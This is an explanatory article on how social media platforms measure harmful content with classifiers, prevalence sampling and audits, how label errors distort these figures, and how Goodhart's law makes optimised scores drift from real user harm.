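# Gaming of content-classifier metrics, and what feed measurements reveal about user wellbeing

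## What do content classifiers, prevalence figures and feed audits measure?

A content classifier is a model that scores how likely a post is to belong to a category such as hate speech or nudity. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees, and the resulting sequence is the user's feed. Social media companies use classifier scores to remove some posts and rank others lower in the feed. Some, including Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also publish statistics on how well they enforce their rules.

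Those statistics are proxies, which are measurements used in place of something hard to measure, in this case harm to users. A proxy can improve while the harm stays the same or gets worse. Improving a metric in this way is called gaming, whether a team does it deliberately or by accident while honestly trying to lower the number.

Even if a company removed every post that broke its rules, it still would not know whether its users were better off. A platform's feed records engagement, such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent, but it does not record wellbeing, meaning how users' lives go or feel to them.

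### One post's path through a platform

In an invented example, a 16-year-old boy photographs a classmate asleep on the school bus, mouth open, and posts the picture with the caption "our queen". His friends say they think it is affectionate, though they may not mean it.

Classifiers inspect a post as a user uploads it. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by Facebook's AI staff, describes what usually happens next. If the classifier score is very high, software may remove the post immediately. Doubtful posts go to paid human reviewers, and the platform may meanwhile demote them, placing them lower in feeds so that fewer people see them. Removing, demoting and labelling posts because of a rule or a score are all forms of enforcement.

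Somebody at the company has to choose the threshold, the score that counts as "very high". TSPA, a professional association for trust and safety workers, gives the example of a system that automatically removes anything scoring over 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. If the bullying classifier gives the bus photo 0.83, the photo joins the queue, where it may wait because Meta prioritizes severe and fast-spreading content.

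Companies change these thresholds. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require "much higher confidence before taking down content" and would rely on user reports for less serious violations (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Under a policy like that, Meta might take no action on content that scored 0.83 until a user reported it.

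When a reviewer does open the photo, she knows neither teenager. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021) acknowledged that a reviewer who doesn't know the people involved can hardly tell bullying from a light-hearted joke, so in some cases Meta will not remove a post until the person it is aimed at reports it. The reviewer leaves the photo up. The recommender system ranks it against everything else it could show each classmate, and the platform records a view every time it appears on a screen. One of those views is by the girl in the picture, who reports it. The photo goes back to the reviewers, and if they remove it, the boy can appeal.

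Meta has been giving AI systems a larger part in this process. But Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* states that users can still report and appeal, and that people still make high-impact decisions such as the final ruling on a disabled account. Either way, the post leaves records, such as a score, a couple of decisions, a view count, a report and perhaps an appeal. The published safety statistics are counts and ratios of these records.

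### Precision, recall and the false positive rate

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake, removing a post it should have left alone or leaving up a post it should have removed. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show why one number cannot describe both. They built a deliberately crude filter that removes any comment containing one of ten keywords, and ran it over 1.7 million comments from news sites that human annotators had already rated for toxicity. In round numbers, with the remaining cells filled in by subtraction, the filter did this:

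| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 33,000 | 24,000 | 57,000 |
| Left up | 67,000 | 1,576,000 | 1,643,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,700,000 |

Precision is the share of removed comments that were toxic (33,000 out of 57,000, or 58%). Recall is the share of toxic comments that the filter removed (33,000 out of 100,000, or 33%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the filter removed (24,000 out of 1,600,000, or 1.5%).

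Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all decisions that were correct, is nearly 95%, even though the filter missed two thirds of the toxic comments. Toxic comments are so rare that a filter that removed nothing would be right 94% of the time. This matters legally because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation without specifying which indicators, and Wei and colleagues worry that companies will choose whichever make them look best.

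Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. With a higher threshold, software removes fewer posts and is right about a larger share of them, so precision goes up and recall goes down. A company that reports only one of the two leaves out how much of the other it gave up.

The choice of denominator can change the impression just as much. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the precision of its enforcement averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. A few months earlier, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had reported that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced on the two platforms in a quarter. Both statements can be true, but the second figure resembles a false positive rate and would look small under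 almost any policy because nearly all content is harmless.

All of these figures also depend on a human's or model's judgement of what is toxic or violating. In the table, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its annotators thought it was. Mistakes in these judgements are called label error, and they affect every number computed from the labels.

### Prevalence, proactive rate and action counts

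Prevalence is the share of content views that went to posts violating a stated policy. Meta estimates it by sampling views and having people label what each one showed. In the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook was 0.07% to 0.08%, or seven to eight views in every 10,000. Meta's *Prevalence*, the page with the official definition, gives a sensible reason for counting views instead of posts: a violating post might reach a million people or nobody.

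Prevalence excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. It also depends on what the rules prohibit, so a post that a company decides to permit stops counting even though it remains just as visible. And because prevalence is a share of views, it can fall without anyone seeing less violating content. If users view twice as many harmless posts and the same number of violating ones, prevalence roughly halves.

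The largest omission concerns severity. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), written by the company's head of data analytics, set out what the company would ideally like to know:

total impact = views of violating content × impact of violating content per view

The article added that views are easy to count but impact is much harder to gauge. Prevalence counts views and treats the impact of each one as constant. Meta's definition explicitly assumes that impact is proportional to views. Under that assumption, a brief view of a bare breast counts the same as a brief view of one in a photo that an ex-boyfriend posted in revenge, if reviewers classify both as nudity.

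The proactive rate is the share of actioned content that the company found before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) reported that its rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but conceded that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". For example, the keyword filter in the table had a proactive rate of 100% because it acted before any user could report anything, but its recall was 33%.

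A percentage of the content Meta acts on is easily mistaken for a percentage of all violating content. Meta's *How technology detects violations* first states that technology finds more than 90% of the content Meta acts on before anyone reports it, and then that technology removes "the vast majority of violating content" before anyone reports it. The first figure does not support the second claim, because it excludes content that Meta never found. Halevy and colleagues, who worked for the company, also define the proactive rate loosely, as a percentage of violating content. A change in the rate does not reliably indicate better or worse detection either. Meta's *Proactive rate* notes that the rate may fall because user reporting has improved.

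Action counts, which record how many pieces of content a company acted on, are the simplest statistic and the hardest to interpret. Meta's *Content actioned* gives the example of spammers who post the same malicious link ten million times. Once Meta detects the link, it removes all ten million posts and the count rises sharply, even though the only change was that some spammers used unsophisticated methods that month. The count also depends on each platform's counting rules. Removing a Facebook post with four photos counts as five actions, while removing the same post from Instagram counts as one.

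A falling count is no easier to interpret because, as Wei and colleagues point out, the number of takedowns depends on the amount of hate speech, the effort put into finding it and the content of the policy. After Meta's changes of January 2025, Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook had acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the lowest figure since 2018. The company had just announced that it would look for less of this content, so the drop is poor evidence that there was less of it on the platform.

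### Violations, bad experiences, satisfaction and wellbeing

A policy violation is a judgement that a post breaks a written rule, and in the case of the girl on the bus, the reviewer decided that the photo did not. A bad experience depends on the person. The girl found the photo humiliating, but the boy's friends did not. Satisfaction is what a user thinks of a post or a feed. If the app had asked the girl that evening whether her feed had been worth her time, she might well have said yes, because the rest of it was about her cousin's new baby and a band she likes. Wellbeing is broader than any of these and changes more slowly, and it includes whether she sleeps properly and whether she dreads the bus.

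If her friends are kind about the photo and she has forgotten it by the weekend, it gave her a bad experience without breaking a rule, spoiling her feed or harming her wellbeing. Other combinations are just as common. War footage may violate a policy on graphic content even though the person watching is glad to have seen it. Someone else may enjoy every post in a feed that keeps him awake until three in the morning.

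Even specialists blur these categories. Halevy and colleagues use the name "prevalence of bad experiences" for the number of times users saw violating posts, a count that would include the war footage once but nothing from the girl's evening. They admit that this measure ignores who the user is, and that some users suffer more than others from the same violation.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

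The general worry about proxies goes back to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, written for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* recounts that he has described the line as a throwaway remark. The version most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

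Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, arrived at a similar law in the same period, possibly earlier. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Departments under pressure to raise it could decline to record complaints, and a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to extra burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the effect more exactly as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, which can happen even when nobody cheats.

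### Who checks the figures

An audit is a structured examination of a recommender system by outsiders, regulators, hired auditors or the company itself. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run automated accounts that pose as users and record what the system shows them. In a data-donation audit, real users give researchers copies of what appeared in their own feeds. A regulator can use legal powers to demand documents and data that outsiders cannot get. A hired auditor checks a company's systems or statements against agreed criteria. A company can also examine itself by running experiments. In a holdout, for instance, it withholds a set of product changes from a random group of users and compares that group with everyone else.

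Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes the accounting firm EY's opinion that the company's enforcement metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated according to specified criteria. This is useful assurance that Meta calculated its numbers in the way it described. It doesn't establish whether they were the right numbers, a question an outside advisory group had considered three years earlier. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) reports that the group found prevalence, actioned content and proactive rate to be reasonable ways of measuring violations. Neither examination covered how much the violations hurt anyone or how users were doing more generally.

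When does a better score mean less harm? And what can measurements of posts, views and clicks establish about wellbeing when nobody measured it?

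## How do platforms estimate how much harmful content people see?

To find out what its classifiers missed, a company has to sample from everything people saw, including posts that no classifier or user flagged, and have someone judge the sample afresh. Wei and colleagues point out that such a sample can also be used to estimate recall, the fraction of all violating posts that the company took down. The sample shows roughly what share of all posts break the rules, and the company can use that share to estimate the total number of violating posts.

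Violations are rare, so estimates from random samples can be imprecise. If 0.1% of views are of violating content and reviewers check 10,000 views at random, they should expect to find about ten violations, give or take six. A team could learn almost nothing from that sample about whether last week's change had cut violations by a tenth.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe how Pinterest, the image-sharing site where they work, estimates how much policy-violating content people see. Its system has produced daily estimates for more than a year.

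### How Pinterest draws its sample

The system treats each day and each policy separately. For every post that anyone saw that day, let C be the number of views, and let Y be 1 if the post violates the policy and 0 if it does not. Prevalence, written θ, is then

θ = Σ(C × Y) ÷ Σ C

or violating views divided by all views.

Pinterest's logs record C for every post, but finding every Y would mean inspecting tens of millions of posts a day. So the company draws a sample. Its safety classifiers have already given most posts a risk score, s, and the chance of drawing a post is proportional to a weight:

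w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk affect a post's sampling weight. Pinterest sets both to 1, which makes the weight roughly the number of views times the risk score. The tiny constant ε gives even the safest-looking post some chance of selection. A post too new to have a score can be given the day's median score. In three policy areas, the share of violating posts was 6 to 11 times higher in samples drawn this way than in samples drawn by views alone.

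A sample like this exaggerates the problem on purpose. Pinterest undoes the exaggeration by dividing each post's contribution by p, the probability of drawing it:

estimated prevalence = Σ(C × Y ÷ p) ÷ Σ(C ÷ p)

Both sums now run over the sample only.

Suppose a site has 100,000 posts, all with the same number of views. The classifier scores 10,000 of them at 0.9 and the other 90,000 at 0.1. A high-scoring post is nine times as likely to be sampled, so each group supplies about half the sample. Reviewers check 200 sampled posts and find 20 violations among the 100 high-scoring ones and one among the 100 low-scoring ones. The raw rate is 21 in 200, or 10.5%. To correct for the uneven sampling, each low-scoring post is counted nine times, which gives a rate of (20 + 9) ÷ (100 + 900), or 2.9%.

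### Why the classifier must not supply the labels

If a platform saved money by skipping the reviewers and counting every post that scored above, say, 0.8 as a violation, it would miss violating posts that the classifier wrongly scored at 0.1. Such posts are also the most likely to remain on the site, because enforcement relies on the same scores. And if the measurement were tied to the enforcement threshold, raising that threshold to 0.9 would make prevalence appear to fall even though users saw just as much violating content as before.

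When the labels come from a source other than the risk score, a bad score only makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation that made the scores progressively worse at separating violating posts from harmless ones. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, while the confidence interval became 27% wider and then 63% wider.

Relying too heavily on the scores when sampling also makes the estimate less precise. With γ at 4, the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1, even though a fifth of the sampled posts were violating. This happened because a few low-scoring posts with enormous weights dominated each estimate. The invented example above has a mild form of this problem, since its one low-scoring violation accounts for nearly a third of the final figure.

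Outside researchers have relied more on classifiers. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, studied comments in 97 popular Reddit communities. Their classifiers flagged suspicious comments, and paid workers then checked a sample of them. The researchers estimated that about 6% of comments in 2016 and 4% in 2020 broke widely shared norms, and that moderators had removed only one in twenty of these in 2016 and one in ten in 2020.

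In that design, a comment could count as a violation only if the classifiers flagged it. The researchers tuned the classifiers for a recall of 0.99 to reduce the number of violations they missed. However, they trained and tested the classifiers on comments that Reddit's moderators had removed, so the method may still miss kinds of abuse that moderators habitually overlook. Their percentages are also much higher than Meta's, partly because the norms cover personal attacks and insults to moderators, and partly because each comment counts once regardless of how many people read it.

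### Language models as labellers

When people labelled Pinterest's samples, the work took days or weeks, and the company measured prevalence monthly or quarterly. A language model that can process images and text now does most of the labelling. It receives the post and a description of the policy that specialists have reviewed, and returns a label with a short reason and a confidence level. According to Dobi and colleagues, this made labelling about 15 times faster from start to finish and cut costs by more than a factor of ten. The system processes over a million posts a day, roughly 100 times as many as people did. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5%.

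Before using a model for a new policy, Pinterest compares the model's labels with those of policy experts on a test set. It also compares the model's prevalence estimates with estimates based on the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically retests the model on new expert-labelled posts in case the model, the content or the policy has changed.

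These checks matter because models disagree. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 percentage points more of the violations than a single trained reviewer did, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 points fewer. A company that switched from one model to the other could see its prevalence figure change even if the content on its site had not. The majority vote of three models scored within 2 points of the single reviewer on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. The majority vote of three human reviewers scored about 3 points higher than the single reviewer.

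### How label errors distort the figure

Two numbers describe the labeller's mistakes: its recall, r, and its false positive rate, f, both calculated here over views. If the true prevalence is θ, then

measured prevalence = r·θ + f·(1 − θ)

When 0.1% of views violate a policy, even a labeller that looks excellent can overestimate prevalence. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1%, the labeller would catch 900 of the 1,000 violating views in a million views and wrongly flag 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. It would flag 1,899 views in total, so measured prevalence would be 0.19%, about 90% too high. More than half of the flagged views would be harmless.

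Low recall distorts the estimate much less when violations are this rare. If r fell to 0.5, the total would be 1,499, which is still 50% too high. Pinterest therefore writes its instructions to the model to minimize false positives while keeping recall acceptable. Low recall matters more when violations are more common. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1%, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true prevalence of about 1%, and above that level the measured figure is too low.

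Label error also makes trends hard to interpret. If the company in the example halved the true prevalence to 0.05%, its measured figure would fall from 0.19% to about 0.145%, a drop of only 24%. If true prevalence stayed the same and the company halved the labeller's false positive rate instead, the figure would fall to 0.14%. Even without anyone manipulating the metric, readers would see almost the same improvement in both cases.

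Anyone who knows r and f can work backwards. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for use with medical screening tests, rearranges the formula:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) gives back the true 0.1%.

The hard part is estimating r and f. The correction assumes that the expert labels used to estimate them are right, up to date, and drawn from the same mix of content as the sample. If posts with many views are harder to judge, rates estimated from an unrepresentative set of posts will be wrong. Pinterest therefore estimates both rates on posts drawn by the same weighted method as the main sample. Even an accurate r can go out of date, because recall may fall once a system optimises against the labeller.

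Pinterest's comparison of models with a human reviewer shows how much the choice of test set matters. In one policy area, the best models' false positive rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than the reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. If that rate held across all views and true prevalence were 0.1%, false positives would far outnumber the views of harmful content. The test set presumably contained far more borderline posts than an ordinary feed, which makes it useful for comparing labellers but unsuitable for correcting a prevalence estimate.

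Estimating a small f also requires checking many posts. If experts review 10,000 harmless posts and find ten false positives, f is probably between 0.04% and 0.16%. With those limits, the corrected estimate of true prevalence ranges from 0.03% to 0.17%, even if everything else is known exactly. That uncertainty is one reason Pinterest does not always apply the correction. Its rule of thumb is to apply it when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, and f is well above that threshold in this example.

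Dobi and colleagues add that Pinterest's false positives are mostly borderline posts, so an inflated figure may still reflect a worse experience for users. This is plausible, but the figure then partly measures exposure to borderline posts, not just harmful ones. Dobi and colleagues also found that inconsistent judgements and shifts in topic often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, and labelling more posts does not fix either problem.

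### What Meta, YouTube and Snap publish

Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence levels confidential. In 2024, Wei and colleagues knew of only three platforms that published theirs: Facebook, YouTube and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. YouTube and Snap call their figure the violative view rate. The three methods differ in important ways and are described in Meta's definition of prevalence, Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* and Snap's *Transparency Report Glossary*.

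| | Meta | YouTube | Snap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | A range for each policy area, or an upper limit if violations are very rare | One rate for all policies together | An overall rate, a rate for severe harms and a rate for each policy |
| Views that can count as violating | Any in a random sample, with more sampling where violations are likelier | Any in a sample of views | Views of content that users reported or Snap acted on |
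| Stated exclusions | Private conversations and some smaller parts of the apps | Spam | Anything other than Snaps and Stories, such as text chats |

Meta's method is similar in principle to Pinterest's. For example, if violations are more common in Groups than in the main feed, Meta samples Groups more heavily. Two people may label each post, and a third settles disagreements. The labelers judge the entire post even if the user saw only part of it, so someone who saw only the first, harmless photo in an album may still count as having viewed a violation.

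Meta publishes 95% confidence ranges and acknowledges that labelling mistakes can affect them, but it does not give r or f. Its recent reports suggest that these mistakes are sometimes larger than the sampling error. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed the increases largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. The next quarter, the nudity figure for Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta also attributed to labelling. An earlier case, involving violent content on Facebook, appears in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024).

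If the retrained reviewers were right, the earlier reviewers had missed a lot of harmful content. If false positives were negligible, a rise as large as Instagram's would require recall to increase by about half, for example from 60% to 90%. The published ranges had not allowed for an error of that size, whichever set of labels was better.

In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. Those reports showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% over two quarters, which Meta credited to language models it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement. The company did not say whether language models also labelled the samples behind that figure. If similar models do both jobs, they may miss the same harmful posts, which would then stay up and be counted as harmless. Pinterest separates enforcement from labelling, but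 this guards against the problem only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

YouTube's single rate is simpler but less informative, since a fall in one kind of violation can hide a rise in another. YouTube (2021) first published the rate at 0.16–0.18%, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. A stricter gambling policy in early 2025 raised it slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Barnett (2021), a statistician Google hired to review the method, called it "thoroughly sensible" in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* after reading company documents and interviewing its data scientists. The review is reasonable evidence that YouTube samples properly, but it does not give outsiders the error rates they would need to correct the result.

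Snap measures its rate differently. Its glossary defines violating content as content "either reported or proactively enforced on" and describes no independent sample. By that definition, a violating post that no user reports and no tool detects does not add to the rate. Suppose ten in every 10,000 views show violating content and Snap learns about one of them. Its rate would be 0.01%. If Snap learned about two, the rate would double to 0.02%, even though users had seen the same content.

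Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives an overall rate of about 0.01% for the second half of 2025, but this does not show that Snapchat is safer than YouTube, whose rate is 0.17%. For false information, Snap reports a rate of 0.00000%. In the same six months, users reported false information about 795,000 times, and Snap took action just over 5,000 times in response. Nearly all of those reports may have been mistaken, but we can't tell from the rate, because it largely reflects Snap's own decisions about them.

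### What a perfect estimate would leave out

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, and they conclude that prevalence reveals problems that reports miss. This is reasonable, since many people never report anything and those who seek out forbidden content are unlikely to report it. But reports may also contain information that prevalence misses, which hints at the gap between counting violations and measuring harm. Because the reports were confirmed, complaints about permitted posts cannot explain the weak correlation. The paper gives no coefficient, and noise in either measure could partly explain the result.

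Prevalence also does not show how views of violating posts are spread across users. If 1,000 out of a million views are of posts promoting self-harm, prevalence is 0.1% whether 1,000 people saw one such post each or 20 people saw 50 each. Pinterest is considering a second measure, the share of daily users who saw at least one violating post. This would distinguish the two cases but might rank them the wrong way round, because the site would look safer when the views were concentrated among 20 people.

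Small percentages also add up over time. At a prevalence of 0.1%, with violations spread evenly, someone who sees 300 posts a day has about a one in four chance of seeing at least one violation that day, and an 88% chance over a week. This is one reason a survey asking users what they have seen in the past week can produce far higher numbers than Meta's prevalence reports.

Severity is easier to include in theory. Halevy and colleagues suggest giving worse violations more weight, so a fully nude photo would count for more than a partly nude one. Someone would have to choose the weights, and that choice would affect every trend in the figure. Snap avoids choosing weights by publishing a separate rate for what it considers severe harms, 0.0003% in its latest report, but this rate has the same weakness as its overall rate.

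Some of the worst harms are too rare to measure by sampling. If reviewers check 10,000 random views and find no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 per billion views. Meta publishes only an upper limit in such cases and warns that small changes in it may mean nothing. For child safety, Halevy and colleagues describe a substitute called the action rate, the percentage of enforcement actions that began with an AI system flagging the content. Like the proactive rate, it leaves out content that nobody found. Snap publishes a figure for child sexual exploitation, 0.00105%, but it appears to reach that precision by counting known cases.

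Halevy and colleagues write that some of the most serious abuse, such as adults grooming children, happens in private messages, which Meta's figures exclude. If abusive users moved from public posts to private messages, measured prevalence could fall while total harm rose.

Finally, some harm breaks no written rule, or breaks one that reviewers can't apply without knowing the people involved. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* specifies that the company's prevalence figure for bullying covers only cases that reviewers can identify without a deeper understanding of context. The photo of the girl asleep on the school bus would probably fall outside it. Each time a classmate saw the photo, Meta would count the view in the total but not as a violation, so its measured prevalence of bullying would fall very slightly.

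## Why does a score stop tracking harm when a system is optimised against it?

Suppose that users of a platform see harmful posts 1,000 times a day, and that the platform's classifier can recognise the post in 800 of those views. Its recall of 80% would be fairly good, compared with 72.4% for the best model in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026). The company removes posts that account for 700 of the 800 views and then uses the same classifier to measure what is left. Harmful views appear to fall from 800 to 100, or by 87.5%, but they actually fall from 1,000 to 300, or by 70%.

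At this stage the metric overstates the improvement, though users are much better off. But the people who would have seen those posts still open the app, and they see other posts instead. Creators may learn to make harmful posts that the classifier misses, or the recommender system may show more of such posts because they hold attention as well as the old ones did. If all 700 views go to harmful posts that the classifier misses, the metric still falls by 87.5%, but true harm returns to its original level.

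| | Recognised | Missed | True total | Measured change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before enforcement | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | | |
| After removal | 100 | 200 | 300 | −87.5% | −70% |
| After refilling | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | −87.5% | 0% |

The classifier did not change, but its recall fell from 80% to 33% when the company removed the posts, and to 10% after the refilling. A company that corrected its figure using the original recall would divide 100 by 0.8 and report 125 harmful views instead of 1,000. An independently labelled sample like Pinterest's would reveal the problem, unless the labellers missed the same posts.

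### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and all of them can occur in a feed.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of the problem. Suppose a team tests 20 changes to its ranking system and launches the one with the largest measured fall in views of harmful content. This change is probably better than average, but measurement error probably also inflated its result, so the real improvement will usually be smaller than the measured one. No metric avoids this effect entirely, because selecting on an inexact metric also selects for its errors.

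Extremal Goodhart occurs when a company pushes a metric outside the range in which it learned what the metric meant. Among people who use an app for 10 to 40 minutes a day, those who use it longer might be more satisfied. A recommender system that maximises time spent may eventually lead some users to scroll for six hours, and for them the relationship may reverse. Perhaps the relationship was always curved, but too slightly to notice at 40 minutes, or perhaps longer use has new effects, such as lost sleep. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the breakdown may be invisible under weak optimisation. For example, a small experiment that raises average use from 30 minutes to 32 stays within the range where longer use was a good sign.

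In causal Goodhart, the company's own action breaks the connection between the metric and the goal. User reports normally rise when people have more bad experiences. If the company hides the report button behind two more menus, reports fall, but people have just as many bad experiences as before.

A subtler version of the problem arises when the score and wellbeing share a cause. Suppose that feeds with many posts from friends produce both more comments and happier users, so the company fills every feed with friends' posts. Users may well be happier, but the remaining differences in comments between feeds now come from other things, such as arguments. The comment count is therefore a worse guide to what the company should do next.

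Adversarial Goodhart involves people with goals of their own. Some already wanted an audience and work around the classifier to reach it. Roblox users, for example, split a forbidden message over several turns or try variants of a blocked one. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), which examines the Chinese video platforms Douyin and Kwai, describes the contest as an asymmetric arms race because evasion takes creators so little effort.

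In other cases, rewarding a metric creates the motive to game it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in India bred cobras because British officials paid for dead ones. A platform that pays creators by the view gives some people their first reason to make clickbait. If a safety team's bonuses depend on the prevalence of violations, the team has a reason to favour a narrower definition of a violation.

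*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of this scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The second point is fair, since Goodhart wrote about what happens when someone applies pressure, whereas a regressional shortfall appears even if nobody reacts. A company can estimate that shortfall and subtract it, but it can't easily do the same for the effect of changes creators have not made yet. In the 1,000-view example, refilling by creators is adversarial, while refilling by the recommender system is closer to extremal, because the feed has moved towards a kind of post that was uncommon when the company tested its classifier.

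### Selecting on a noisy measurement

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse selection with a simple equation:

M = G + ξ

A candidate might be a post, a ranking change or a whole algorithm. G is its true value, M is its measured value, and ξ (xi) is the error. Optimising means keeping only the candidates with the highest M.

If G and ξ are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero, the expected true value of a candidate with score m is

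expected G = m × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

where Var is the variance. Suppose that the true effects of a team's ranking changes have a standard deviation of 1%, and so do the errors in measuring them. On average, half of any measured gain is then real. The best of 20 changes will typically appear to cut harm by 2.6% and will actually cut it by 1.3%. The best of 1,000 will appear to cut harm by 4.6% and will actually cut it by 2.3%. Testing more changes makes the disappointment larger, but it also makes the true gain larger.

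*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this outcome benign. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between the score M and the true value G falls towards zero among the remaining candidates, so the score gets worse at telling them apart, but their expected true value keeps rising without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the error to depend on the goal. If c is the covariance between them, the fraction of m that is real becomes

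(Var(G) + c) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c)

This is positive whenever the goal varies more than the error. It can be negative if the errors are large and tend to raise the scores of the worst candidates. For example, with Var(G) = 1, Var(ξ) = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of M goes with a quarter of a point less of G. A company could detect this before using the metric by checking it against the goal on ordinary data, because the two are negatively correlated even before optimisation.

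### When extreme errors are common

The reassuring result for normal distributions depends on extreme errors being very rare. Errors beyond eight standard deviations are about 50 billion times rarer than errors beyond four. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extremes become rarer much more slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use power laws, in which the probability density of an error of size x is proportional to x^−β. If β is 3.5, errors beyond twice any given size are less than six times rarer than errors beyond that size.

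El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish two forms of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, further optimisation stops helping. In the strong form, it does damage.

In one example of the weak form, the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, whose tail is thicker than a normal distribution's but thinner than a power law's. Exponential errors above a threshold exceed it by the same average amount, whatever the threshold. Once the required score is high enough, good and bad candidates that pass therefore exceed it by the same amount on average, so a higher score gives no further information about the goal. The expected goal then plateaus, however strict the selection becomes.

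Power-law errors lead to the strong form, in which the worst candidates that pass tend to score highest, because the expected overshoot grows with the size of the error needed to pass. Suppose β is 3.5 and the required score is 2. A candidate whose true value is 1 needs an error of at least 1 to pass, and if it passes, its average score is 2.67. A candidate whose true value is 0 needs an error of at least 2, which is less likely, but if it passes, its average score is 3.33.

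If typical errors are very small, the expected true value first climbs from 0.5 to nearly 1 as the required score rises. Once that score is higher than any candidate could honestly earn, the gain drains away:

| Required score | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.52 |

In the limit, the expected value returns to 0.5, which is what the company would have had without selecting. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the same for independent errors whose tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. The word "catastrophic" is a little misleading, since the company loses everything it gained but ends up no worse off than when it began.

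The outcome also depends on how the true values are distributed. If they follow a power law with a heavier tail than the errors, the correlation between score and true value among top candidates approaches 1, and the metric becomes more accurate the harder the company optimises it. This happens because a few posts or ranking changes are so much better than the rest that no plausible error could give another candidate a similar score.

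How strict selection must be before it does damage varies widely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use their results for goals with an upper limit to give a rough warning that, with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting much less than the top half of candidates may be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. But when the goal also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the errors, damage began only at about the top one in four million. A team that picks the best of 20 ranking changes is far from that threshold, but a recommender system that chooses a few dozen posts from many millions may be near it.

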